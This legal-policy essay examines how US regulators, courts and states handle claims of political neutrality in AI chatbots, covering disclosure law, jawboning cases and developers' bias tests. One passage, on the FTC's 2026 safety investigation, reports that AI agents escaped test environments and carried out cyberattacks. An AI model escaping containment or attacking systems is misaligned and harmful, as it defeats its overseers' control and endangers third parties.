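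| "Balanced" | The answers, and some standard of balance | Yes, unless records reveal a deliberate tilt |

The claim about the system prompt is the easiest to check, but it could be true and still mislead. A developer might leave politics out of the prompt and fine-tune the model to favour one party instead. Customers would probably take the claim to mean that the company had not steered the chatbot politically at all, just as Kraft's customers took a true statement about milk to be a promise about calcium. The official would therefore also need the training records. People could also disagree about what counts as a political instruction. An instruction to distrust certain news outlets might qualify even if it mentions no party or candidate.

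Design records can disprove a claim of balance more easily than they can confirm it. If the records contain no instruction to favour one side, the official has only the chatbot's answers as evidence, and would have to decide how much weight a fair answer gives to each side of a dispute such as abortion or gun control. For that reason, an official without design evidence should not bring the case.

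An official also can't avoid the problem by banning every claim of political neutrality. Ohio defended a similarly broad restriction on lawyers' advertisements by arguing that separating deceptive legal advice from honest advice was too difficult. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), reasoning that commercial information is valuable enough to make regulators do the work of separating true claims from false ones.

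### Disclosure as a remedy

*Zauderer* is also the leading case on required disclosures. The lawyer had advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they recovered nothing. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Court upheld that part of the discipline.

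The Court reasoned that a disclosure requirement, unlike a ban, adds to the information the public receives. An advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its services. The government may therefore require advertisers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio did not need a survey to show that people were likely to be misled, because many people do not know that lawyers distinguish "fees" from "costs".

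This standard is much easier for the government to meet than the full *Central Hudson* test. If a developer fine-tuned its model on political examples and then advertised that its prompt contained no political instructions, it could hardly object to adding a sentence about the fine-tuning.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed the rule. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was true, but the Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". *The Demise of Zauderer* (Stenz, 2019) explains that other courts applying the standard had asked only whether a disclosure was true. After *NIFLA*, a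 true statement can be too controversial for the government to require under *Zauderer*'s easier standard.

The Ninth Circuit set a further limit in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a 2022 California law. The law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how their terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. An omission or misstatement could cost a company up to $15,000 per violation per day. The trial judge applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that companies only had to identify their existing policies.

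The Ninth Circuit disagreed and ordered a preliminary injunction against those parts of the law. It held that the reports would make each company express views on disputed questions, such as whether posts about election fraud are misinformation, using categories the state chose. Because the reports were not commercial speech, the law had to pass strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that it could. The court suggested that a company might instead disclose whether it moderates a category of content without defining that category, but it did not say it would uphold such a law.

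The court considered a hypothetical law requiring a platform to reveal its managers' political affiliations. Some customers would want this information because they might worry that the managers' politics would skew the platform's content, but the court said that their interest would not make the disclosure commercial speech. By the same reasoning, the FTC cannot justify requiring a developer to disclose its politics merely by showing that users would like to know them.

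Some critics want stronger protection for companies. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, thinks the court should have relied on how compelled reports distort editorial choices rather than on a debatable definition of commercial speech. Goldman (2023), in *Zauderer and Compelled Editorial Transparency*, had argued that laws forcing internet services to disclose their editorial decisions do not qualify for the easier *Zauderer* standard. Courts have not gone that far. Two other federal appeals courts applied *Zauderer* to disclosure rules in the Texas and Florida platform laws, and the Ninth Circuit distinguished those rules because they did not single out controversial subjects.

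### How prominent the FTC wants the notice to be

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would let a company that steers its model avoid liability through a sufficiently prominent notice making clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Reed Smith (2026) reads the proposal as asking companies to give this notice repeatedly. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the notice must plainly dispel the idea that the system aims for the most accurate answer.

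Sayyed finds that requiring disclosures to be prominent is consistent with established deception law. He is right where a company has made a prominent claim. If "unbiased" fills the top of a web page, a small grey correction at the bottom will not help many customers.

However, the FTC does not specify how much disclosure is enough. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), written jointly with EFF, objects that the agency prescribes no content, form or threshold. The ACLU warns that such an open-ended standard would give the agency wide discretion to police editorial decisions. *Zauderer* gives this complaint some support. Ohio had not said exactly what a lawyer must disclose, and the U.S. Supreme Court called the vagueness "unfortunate". It added that disbarring a lawyer under such a rule might raise serious due process concerns.

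A notice can also be too prominent. In *NIFLA*, the Court struck down a second notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres as unduly burdensome. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

A permanent warning on a chatbot would probably be less of a burden than that, but it could appear mostly where it isn't needed. If one conversation in fifty touched on politics, a fixed banner about political instructions would appear in 49 conversations about topics like recipes, code and homework for every one in which it was useful, and users would soon stop reading it.

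### Two sample disclosures

The wording of a notice matters even more than its size. Suppose a developer's system prompt tells its chatbot to mention past discrimination whenever a user asks why incomes differ between ethnic groups. The developer has also advertised the chatbot as accurate. It might add this notice:

> We instruct this chatbot to mention past discrimination when users ask why incomes differ between ethnic groups. You can read the full instruction here.

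Or it might use words closer to the FTC's own description of the problem:

> This chatbot puts ideological goals ahead of accuracy when it answers questions about race.

Anyone can check the first notice against the system prompt. The notice contains no judgement about whether the instruction is a good idea, so it is useful both to users who approve of the instruction and to users who dislike it.

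The second notice could be challenged on several grounds. "Ideological" is a judgement, and so is the claim that the instruction reduces accuracy. An economist who thinks past discrimination explains much of the income gap would say that the instruction makes the answers more accurate. The subject is also at least as controversial as those in *X Corp.*, and the company would have to express an opinion about its own design in the government's terms.

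The company would also have to disparage its own product. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite a 2015 case about a federal rule on minerals from conflict zones, in which an appeals court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself". They describe the FTC's notice as a compelled "profession of belief". A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the second notice, and the government would then have to explain why the first notice was not enough.

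The FTC could correctly reply that it has not written either notice and that companies may choose their own words. Sayyed agrees that a company remains free to describe its objectives voluntarily. But the first notice might not satisfy the FTC, because in it the company discloses an instruction without conceding that the instruction conflicts with accuracy. The FTC wants users to understand that the company has put another objective first. A cautious developer would therefore have a reason to move towards the second notice. Sayyed sensibly suggests that the FTC state that an accurate, factual description of the system is enough.

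A factual notice can still embarrass the developer that has to issue it. If the developer had advertised that its chatbot had no political instructions, a court might order it to admit that the chatbot had one. The developer would be correcting its own false statement of fact and would not have to call itself ideological.

Even the first notice would carry some legal risk if the government required it by law. A court could read *NIFLA* broadly and decide that a disclosure about race and income is controversial even when it is worded neutrally. The better reading is that the notice qualifies because it describes the company's own product, unlike the notice for licensed clinics in *NIFLA*.

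### Publishing prompts and test results

The three groups also propose ways to inform users without labels. Companies could publish model cards, which are standard summaries of a model's technical features. They could also publish their system prompts. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about these prompts. The Trump administration's July 2025 order on federal AI purchases already lets vendors disclose ideological judgements by sharing their system prompts.

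The groups argue that requiring a company to publish its prompt burdens speech less because the text already exists. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp.* weakens this argument, at least in the western states that the court covers. California had made a similar point about companies' existing moderation policies, and the court called it "immaterial or at least non-dispositive". But California wanted companies to restate their policies in the state's categories, whereas a developer could publish its prompt word for word. The court also did not decide whether a state may require companies to report the text of their terms of service.

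Publishing the prompt would have exposed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, but it would not reveal a slant that came from fine-tuning. A developer could therefore hide its aims by moving them from the prompt into the training. Test results would help reveal such a slant because they measure the finished model's behavior. However, the three groups concede that existing benchmarks are too unreliable for a mandatory disclosure and that requiring them now would probably raise First Amendment concerns. They prefer to use benchmarks as evidence for claims that companies choose to make, so a developer that made no claims about its chatbot's politics would not have to publish any results.

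### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law and has persuaded several chatbot companies to display warnings. In June 2025 it opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users that its chatbot might produce false information, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). ECC-Net Italy's *Artificial Intelligence* says the company was suspected of violating Articles 20, 21 and 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which prohibit unfair practices, misleading actions and misleading omissions.

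DeepSeek had displayed a short notice that users were dealing with an AI system whose replies were "for reference only". It had not translated this into Italian, as GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* recounts. DeepSeek told the authority that nobody had found a way to eliminate hallucinations completely. To end the case, it promised to do four things within 90 days:

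- Place a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to "always verify the accuracy of the responses", with another banner on the registration page.
- Show an additional warning within conversations on sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and finance.
- Translate its terms and conditions into Italian.
- Reduce hallucinations through better data, further training and access to current information.

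The AGCM accepted these commitments on December 16, 2025. It later closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI. It found no infringement in any of the three cases, according to its *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports no fines.

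In the DeepSeek case, the AGCM objected to the lack of a clear warning about false answers of any kind, regardless of political slant. The FTC's priorities are almost the reverse, since it largely exempts hallucinations and targets deliberate steering. DeepSeek's banner would not protect a developer under the FTC's theory, because a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes does not tell users whether the developer intended some of them.

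American officials could probably require a similar banner under *Zauderer*, because DeepSeek itself acknowledges that chatbots make mistakes. They could also borrow the idea of a separate warning for sensitive subjects. For example, a developer could show its notice about political instructions only when a user asks a political question.

One of DeepSeek's technical promises, to give priority to "reputable and authoritative sources" when its chatbot looks up current information, would be harder for an American agency to copy. If an agency ordered a developer to do this for political questions, somebody would have to decide whether Fox News or the New York Times qualified, and the agency would then be regulating the chatbot's answers rather than the company's advertising.

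## Investigations as pressure, and the limits courts have set

DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI all changed what they tell their users, although Italy's AGCM never found that they had broken the law. American officials can also get companies to change without winning a case, even companies that would probably win in court.

### Why a weak claim can change a company's conduct

An investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages of documents and attended at least ten working sessions with its staff, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The staff then asked for more. Google and OpenAI can afford more lawyers than NewsGuard can, but their records of how they train their models are also far more extensive than NewsGuard's records.

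The documents a company hands over may hurt it more than the legal bills. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that officials who send letters like Missouri's often do not need to win in court. They may find and publish emails in which employees insult conservatives, then use the embarrassment to demand changes. Platformer reports that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, has used this method for years. In March 2025 he subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products.

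AI companies also want government contracts. In July 2025, days after Missouri sent its letters, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Those contracts come from the administration of the president whom the chatbots had ranked last, not from state attorneys general. A company in a dispute with that administration risks losing its federal business. In February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, according to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026). That dispute was about the military's use of Anthropic's models, not about chatbot answers.

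Finally, a developer can give in easily. Suppose Missouri demands a developer's records and threatens a penalty of $100 million. Its lawyers give the state a 2% chance of winning, so the expected penalty is $2 million, and they expect the response to cost another $3 million. The developer might avoid most of this $5 million by adding a line to the system prompt that makes the chatbot decline to rank presidents. An engineer could do that in an afternoon, and few users would notice. By contrast, a newspaper would have to persuade its reporters to soften their coverage, and readers could compare its old articles with its new ones.

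There is no public evidence that any of the four companies changed its chatbot's answers because of Missouri's letters, but such a change would leave little evidence outside the company.

### One demand, from letter to settlement

The table follows a demand from a state attorney general who suspects that a chatbot has a hidden slant.

| Stage | What happens | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary letter | The attorney general alleges a possible violation and asks for documents | Stop an unlawful threat, if the company sues |
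| Civil investigative demand | The company receives a formal order with a return date | Narrow it or set it aside; a federal court may block it if it burdens First Amendment rights |
| Negotiation | The company hands over documents in batches and argues about the rest | Usually nothing, because neither side has asked |
| Enforcement | The state asks a judge to compel the company to comply | Refuse, or order the company to produce only part of the material |
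| Lawsuit | The state alleges deception and seeks penalties | Dismiss the case, or make the state prove it |
| Settlement | The company accepts binding duties | A judge may have to sign the agreement but will rarely test the legal theory behind it |

A company can settle at any stage, including before it receives a formal demand. It is most exposed to pressure during negotiation, when it is paying lawyers and handing over documents without a judge supervising. If it settles with the FTC through an administrative consent order, no judge reviews the agreement.

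### Coercion and retaliation

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change. This informal pressure, often called jawboning, becomes unconstitutional coercion when an official threatens a company in order to suppress speech that the government could not ban directly. For example, Missouri would be coercing Google if it threatened to sue unless Gemini moved Trump up its list. Retaliation means harming somebody because of what they have already said, and a single letter can be both coercion and retaliation. Missouri would be retaliating if it sued Google to punish it for the old list, whatever Gemini said next.

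The main precedent on coercion is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It told them that if they cooperated, it would not need to recommend prosecution, and it gave copies to local police. The commission could not punish anyone itself, but one wholesaler stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies. The Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" from officials.

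In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court restated the test. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, after a school shooting in 2018. The NRA alleged that she had also told Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described coercion. A court must ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It considers four factors, none of them decisive alone:

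- the official's wording and tone
- the official's power over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

Some of the NRA-branded insurance broke New York law, but the Court held that these violations did not entitle Vullo to use her enforcement powers against the NRA's advocacy. Even so, in 2025 an appeals court found her immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer that sued an official might therefore get an injunction but no damages.

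In a retaliation case, a plaintiff must prove that its speech was protected, that the official did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the official acted because of the speech. The official can win by showing that they would have done the same thing without the speech.

### Proving cause

Andrew Bailey had himself accused the federal government of jawboning. As attorney general, he led Missouri's side of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and several social media users alleged that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19, vaccines and other subjects. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the administration had coerced anyone, because it found that none of the plaintiffs had standing, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. The platforms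 had their own reasons for removing such posts and had removed many before officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials or show that officials were likely to cause more.

A user who noticed that ChatGPT had become kinder to Trump would face the same problem. OpenAI changes its models often, for many reasons, and the user could not easily show that an official's letter had caused this change. OpenAI could show it from the letter and its own records, but a company that has quietly given in has little reason to sue.

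Critics of jawboning sometimes assume causation too readily. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that the FTC's 2025 inquiry into "tech censorship" worked, since Meta later loosened its moderation rules. But Meta had announced a broad relaxation in January 2025, a month before the inquiry opened. Meta may have made that announcement to please the incoming administration, but it can't have been responding to the inquiry.

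Causation is much easier to prove when an official claims credit. Techdirt's *Andrew Ferguson* recounts an April 2026 court ruling against Pam Bondi, the former US attorney general, who had demanded that technology companies remove content and then boasted about it on Fox News. Meta and Apple had removed groups and apps that she disliked.

### Media Matters against two states and the FTC

The closest precedents for a developer involve Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that X was showing major brands' ads next to pro-Nazi posts. Several companies paused their advertising, and X's owner, Elon Musk, sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, Ken Paxton and Andrew Bailey, then opened consumer protection investigations and sent Media Matters civil investigative demands.

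Media Matters sued in federal court, arguing that Texas and Missouri were retaliating against its journalism. It won preliminary injunctions against Texas in April 2024 and Missouri that August, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in its favour in May 2025, according to a list of statements by Media Matters. Bailey had relied on the Merchandising Practices Act, which he later invoked against the chatbot companies. A federal judge had blocked his earlier use of the Act less than a year before his office wrote to Microsoft in July 2025.

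The FTC opened its own investigation in May 2025 into whether Media Matters had colluded with advertisers. According to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the agency demanded the group's budgets, its regular financial statements, and all its studies of advertising on social media, with the data and code behind them. It also demanded all communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

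In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation says federal courts almost never stop an agency from enforcing a demand before the agency has tried to enforce it.

In October 2025, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending the injunction while the FTC appealed. The majority noted that the agency had not identified any law that Media Matters might have broken (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair*, 2025). But it left the FTC free to prove later that it would have issued the demand anyway, and it confined its reasoning to the "unique and (thus far) undisputed facts" of the case (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media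 Matters*).

The appeals court never ruled on the injunction itself. Bensur reports in *FTC settles with watchdog journalism non-profit Media Matters for America* that the two sides settled after the court heard argument. In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the issue. Media Matters accused the FTC of trying to avoid an adverse decision, but dropped its suit on May 4 in return for the agency's promise never to send it a "substantially similar" demand. The promise does not protect other targets, and they have no final appellate ruling to cite.

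### NewsGuard against the FTC

NewsGuard received its demand in the same month as Media Matters but cooperated for about eight months before objecting. It asked the FTC to cancel the demand in January 2026 and sued on February 6. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson on the agency's "tremendous array of investigative tools" and "coercive power", and alleges that he wanted to force online publishers to "Do what we say". According to Law360's *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission et al*, the FTC replied that NewsGuard had mischaracterised his remarks and could not show that an antitrust investigation was retaliation. At a hearing in March, a judge called the agency's subpoenas "exceedingly broad".

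The FTC withdrew this demand in April too. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the FTC told the court it no longer needed the investigation because the advertising agencies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis had agreed in a settlement not to collude in using NewsGuard or similar ratings to control how they bought advertising. NewsGuard replied that the settlement, like the conditions on Omnicom's merger, kept customers from using its ratings.

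Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October 2026 D.C. Circuit judges asked its lawyer what kind of harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The two cases suggest that a company should go to court early. Media Matters sued about a month after the FTC opened its investigation and got an injunction while the demand was still in force. NewsGuard cooperated for months, and the FTC had withdrawn its demand by the time the judge ruled. A developer would also have to consider its business customers, because an agency that drops its demand may already have obtained what it wanted from them.

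### How soon a company can sue

A company usually can't challenge an investigative demand in federal court until the agency tries to enforce it. According to the blog Notice & Comment, the D.C. Circuit makes an exception for some First Amendment challenges. Other courts have been stricter.

Days after Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton demanded the company's records on content moderation. He said he was investigating whether Twitter had misled Texans about its policies, which is close to the theory officials now apply to chatbots. Twitter sued, calling the demand retaliation, but in *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022) the Ninth Circuit held that it had sued too early. Paxton had not yet accused Twitter of anything, the facts were undeveloped, and Twitter could refuse to comply without penalty unless Texas went to court.

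The Supreme Court undermined part of that reasoning in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. Matthew Platkin, a Democrat who preceded Jennifer Davenport as New Jersey's attorney general, had been investigating whether a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres had engaged in "deceptive or otherwise unlawful conduct", according to Good Morning America's *Supreme Court unanimously says anti-abortion pregnancy centers can fight subpoena* (2026). He subpoenaed thousands of pages, including donors' names. His investigation was one of several by Democratic state officials into whether such centres mislead patients and donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight*.

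On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that First Choice had standing to challenge the subpoena in federal court, even though no state court had yet ordered it to comply. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the injury occurs "not just when a demand is enforced but when it is made" (quoted in Singer, Stempson and colleagues, *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AGs Subpoena Power Over Donor Information*, 2026). New Jersey had exempted donations made through one website, but the Court held that this did not remove the burden. A protective order keeping donors' names from the public would not remove it either, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) explains.

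King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) advises that companies can use the ruling against civil investigative demands as well as subpoenas. *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* (Dreid, 2026) reports that Media Matters cited the ruling within days in its own dispute with the FTC. The ruling has two limits for a chatbot developer. First, it concerned donor privacy, which courts have protected since the 1950s. A developer's training records are not a donor list, so the developer would have to argue that the demand burdens its editorial judgement, which is plausible but untested. Second, the ruling settled only whether First Choice could sue. In June the Supreme Court's *First Choice Women’s Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) judgment sent the case back to the Third Circuit.

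### Missouri's letters under these tests

The four *Vullo* factors mostly favour a coercion claim against Bailey's office.

| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Bailey promised to "aggressively push back" against what he called censorship of Trump | The letter to Microsoft asked for "voluntary compliance" |
| Power over the companies | He could issue formal demands and seek penalties | None of any weight |
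| How the companies understood it | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Adverse consequences | The letter raised a possible violation of state law and the loss of Section 230 protection | It set no deadline and named no penalty |

The request for voluntary compliance would not help Missouri much, because the Rhode Island commission had also asked for cooperation. Missouri's best defence would be that it asked for documents and never told the companies to change a ranking. But Bailey publicly objected to the chatbots' answers, so a court could infer that he wanted different ones.

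A retaliation claim would have strong evidence of motive, because Bailey's office selected companies by how it believed their chatbots had ranked Trump. It is less clear that a voluntary letter would deter a company as large as Google from speaking. Microsoft might have a claim even though Copilot had refused to rank the presidents at all. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), the Supreme Court let a police officer sue after his superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. The Court held that the government's reason for acting was what mattered. Heffernan was a public employee, so a court would have to extend the ruling to cover Microsoft.

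Either claim would also require a court to accept that chatbot answers are protected speech. Even if a court did, a lawsuit filed now would probably fail. Bailey has left office and his successor has not publicly pursued the letters, so a judge would see no continuing threat to stop.

### Whether the FTC's proposal invites jawboning

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that the FTC's proposed policy on chatbots creates the conditions for jawboning. Since the FTC admits that it is hard to define what counts as bias, a cautious developer will avoid anything the current commissioners might dislike. If the chairman complains about an answer, the developer may change it without asking whether the FTC could win a case.

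The groups compare the proposal to *Bantam Books*, in which the commission's lists were not legally binding either. The comparison is only partly right, because Rhode Island's commission told distributors which books it objected to, while the FTC has not told any developer which answers to change. If the FTC adopted the policy and then sent a developer a list of objectionable answers, the comparison would be much stronger. Similarly, Vullo's general guidance to insurers looked more threatening because of what she had allegedly told Lloyd's in private.

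The groups also predict that the FTC would enforce the policy unequally. They note that xAI won a defence contract worth up to $200 million shortly after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and that the FTC has never acted against the company over Grok's steering. The contract is poor evidence of favouritism, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google won contracts with the same ceiling that week. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is better evidence of hostility, although it came from the president and the military, not the FTC.

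In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act, which would make such pressure easier to challenge. It would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI companies into adding, altering or removing generated speech. As the groups describe it, the bill covers only federal officials, so it would not have applied to Bailey.

### The officials' reply

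Officials reply that investigating possible fraud is ordinary work and that asking someone a question is not a punishment. The law gives them substantial support. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that a company is obeying the law. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Court did not decide whether a retaliatory investigation could by itself violate the Constitution.

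The argument is particularly strong for chatbots, because only the developer's records can reveal a secret political instruction. If developers could block every demand by citing the First Amendment, they could lie about their products with little risk. In the Media Matters case, the FTC warned that the injunction could endanger other government investigations, according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight*, published by Today's General Counsel. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented, called the evidence of retaliation "sparse".

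The recipient of an investigative demand has to preserve documents, hire lawyers and perhaps reveal confidential plans. In *First Choice*, all nine justices accepted that an unenforced demand can cause a constitutional injury. The courts in the Media Matters cases blocked particular demands because the evidence suggested that officials had sent them to punish speech, but they did not stop officials from investigating fraud in general.

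An official genuinely concerned about deception can avoid most of this trouble by quoting the developer's claim of neutrality, sending the same demand to every company making such a claim, and asking only for system prompts, instructions to raters and the results of political tests. A developer would struggle to call that retaliation, regardless of which president its chatbot's answers favored.

An agency may still sue a group that has successfully challenged its demand. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit, a month after a federal court had found the agency's investigation of the group unconstitutional.

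### The FTC's 2026 safety investigation

The FTC is already investigating the companies most likely to face its chatbot policy, though that investigation concerns safety. On September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

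On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to compel top executives to testify (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the subpoenas concern possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi's account does not mention political answers, so this is not a case about political slant.

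The investigation does give both companies another matter before the same agency. News of it came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Ferguson also co-chairs the president's task force on AI. If he wrote to OpenAI about how ChatGPT describes a politician, the company would have to consider his vote in the safety investigation when it replied.

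## What political neutrality means in a model, and what legal pressure does to it

A developer that changes a chatbot's answers to satisfy an official can say the change makes the chatbot more neutral. That may be true in one sense of the word and false in another, because people who argue about chatbots use "neutral" in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of neutrality

The Missouri dispute arose from a request that chatbots rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Each meaning of political neutrality calls for a different answer to that request.

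| Meaning of "neutral" | A neutral response to the ranking question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Apply the same criteria to all five presidents, and argue for putting Biden last as willingly as for putting Trump last | A model can treat both sides equally and be wrong about both |
| Agreement with evidence | State each president's remarks and policies correctly, and rank them only by a criterion the user supplies | Facts do not settle how much each remark or policy should count |
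| Matching the spread of public opinion | Report how many people would put each president last | The public may be mistaken, and its views change |
| Refusing to take sides | Decline to rank them | The user learns nothing, and silence may help one side |

Copilot's refusal was neutral only in the last sense. Suppose 45% of adults would rank Trump last and 25% would rank Biden last. A model that matched public opinion would give more space to the case against Trump, while one that treated mirrored requests equally would give both cases the same space. If many people based their opinions on a quotation falsely attributed to a president, a model that followed the evidence would have to contradict them.

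*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral. Moderation is itself a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. People's views also enter a model through its training text and the ratings of its answers. The paper therefore proposes eight ways of approximating neutrality, some of which conflict. For example, a model gives everyone the same answer under "uniform neutrality" but mirrors each user's own politics under "reflective neutrality".

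Their argument is convincing as far as it goes, but a developer can still make and keep a definite promise about one kind of neutrality. The argument also helps explain why more balance is not always better. When they tested four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints on 69% of questions about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer.

### What the developers' own tests measure

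OpenAI's test looks for bias in the way ChatGPT discusses politics. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that runs from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of its GPT-5 model then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

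- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. That figure includes responses about recipes and code, so it is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased. If a service gave a billion responses a day, 0.01% would be 100,000.

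Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests equal treatment more directly. The company gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as defending Republican healthcare policy and defending the Democratic one. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

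Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. This is less of a concern because GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise reached only 85% agreement. A bigger problem is that Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt that asks for balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. GPT-5's lower score may therefore not describe ChatGPT as consumers use it.

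The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as equal treatment even though one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, did not do what the user had asked. Two graders can apply different meanings of neutrality even with a written rubric.

### What users and outside testers found

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge models' political slant. In their 2025 study, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics in 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They judged Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.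 According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

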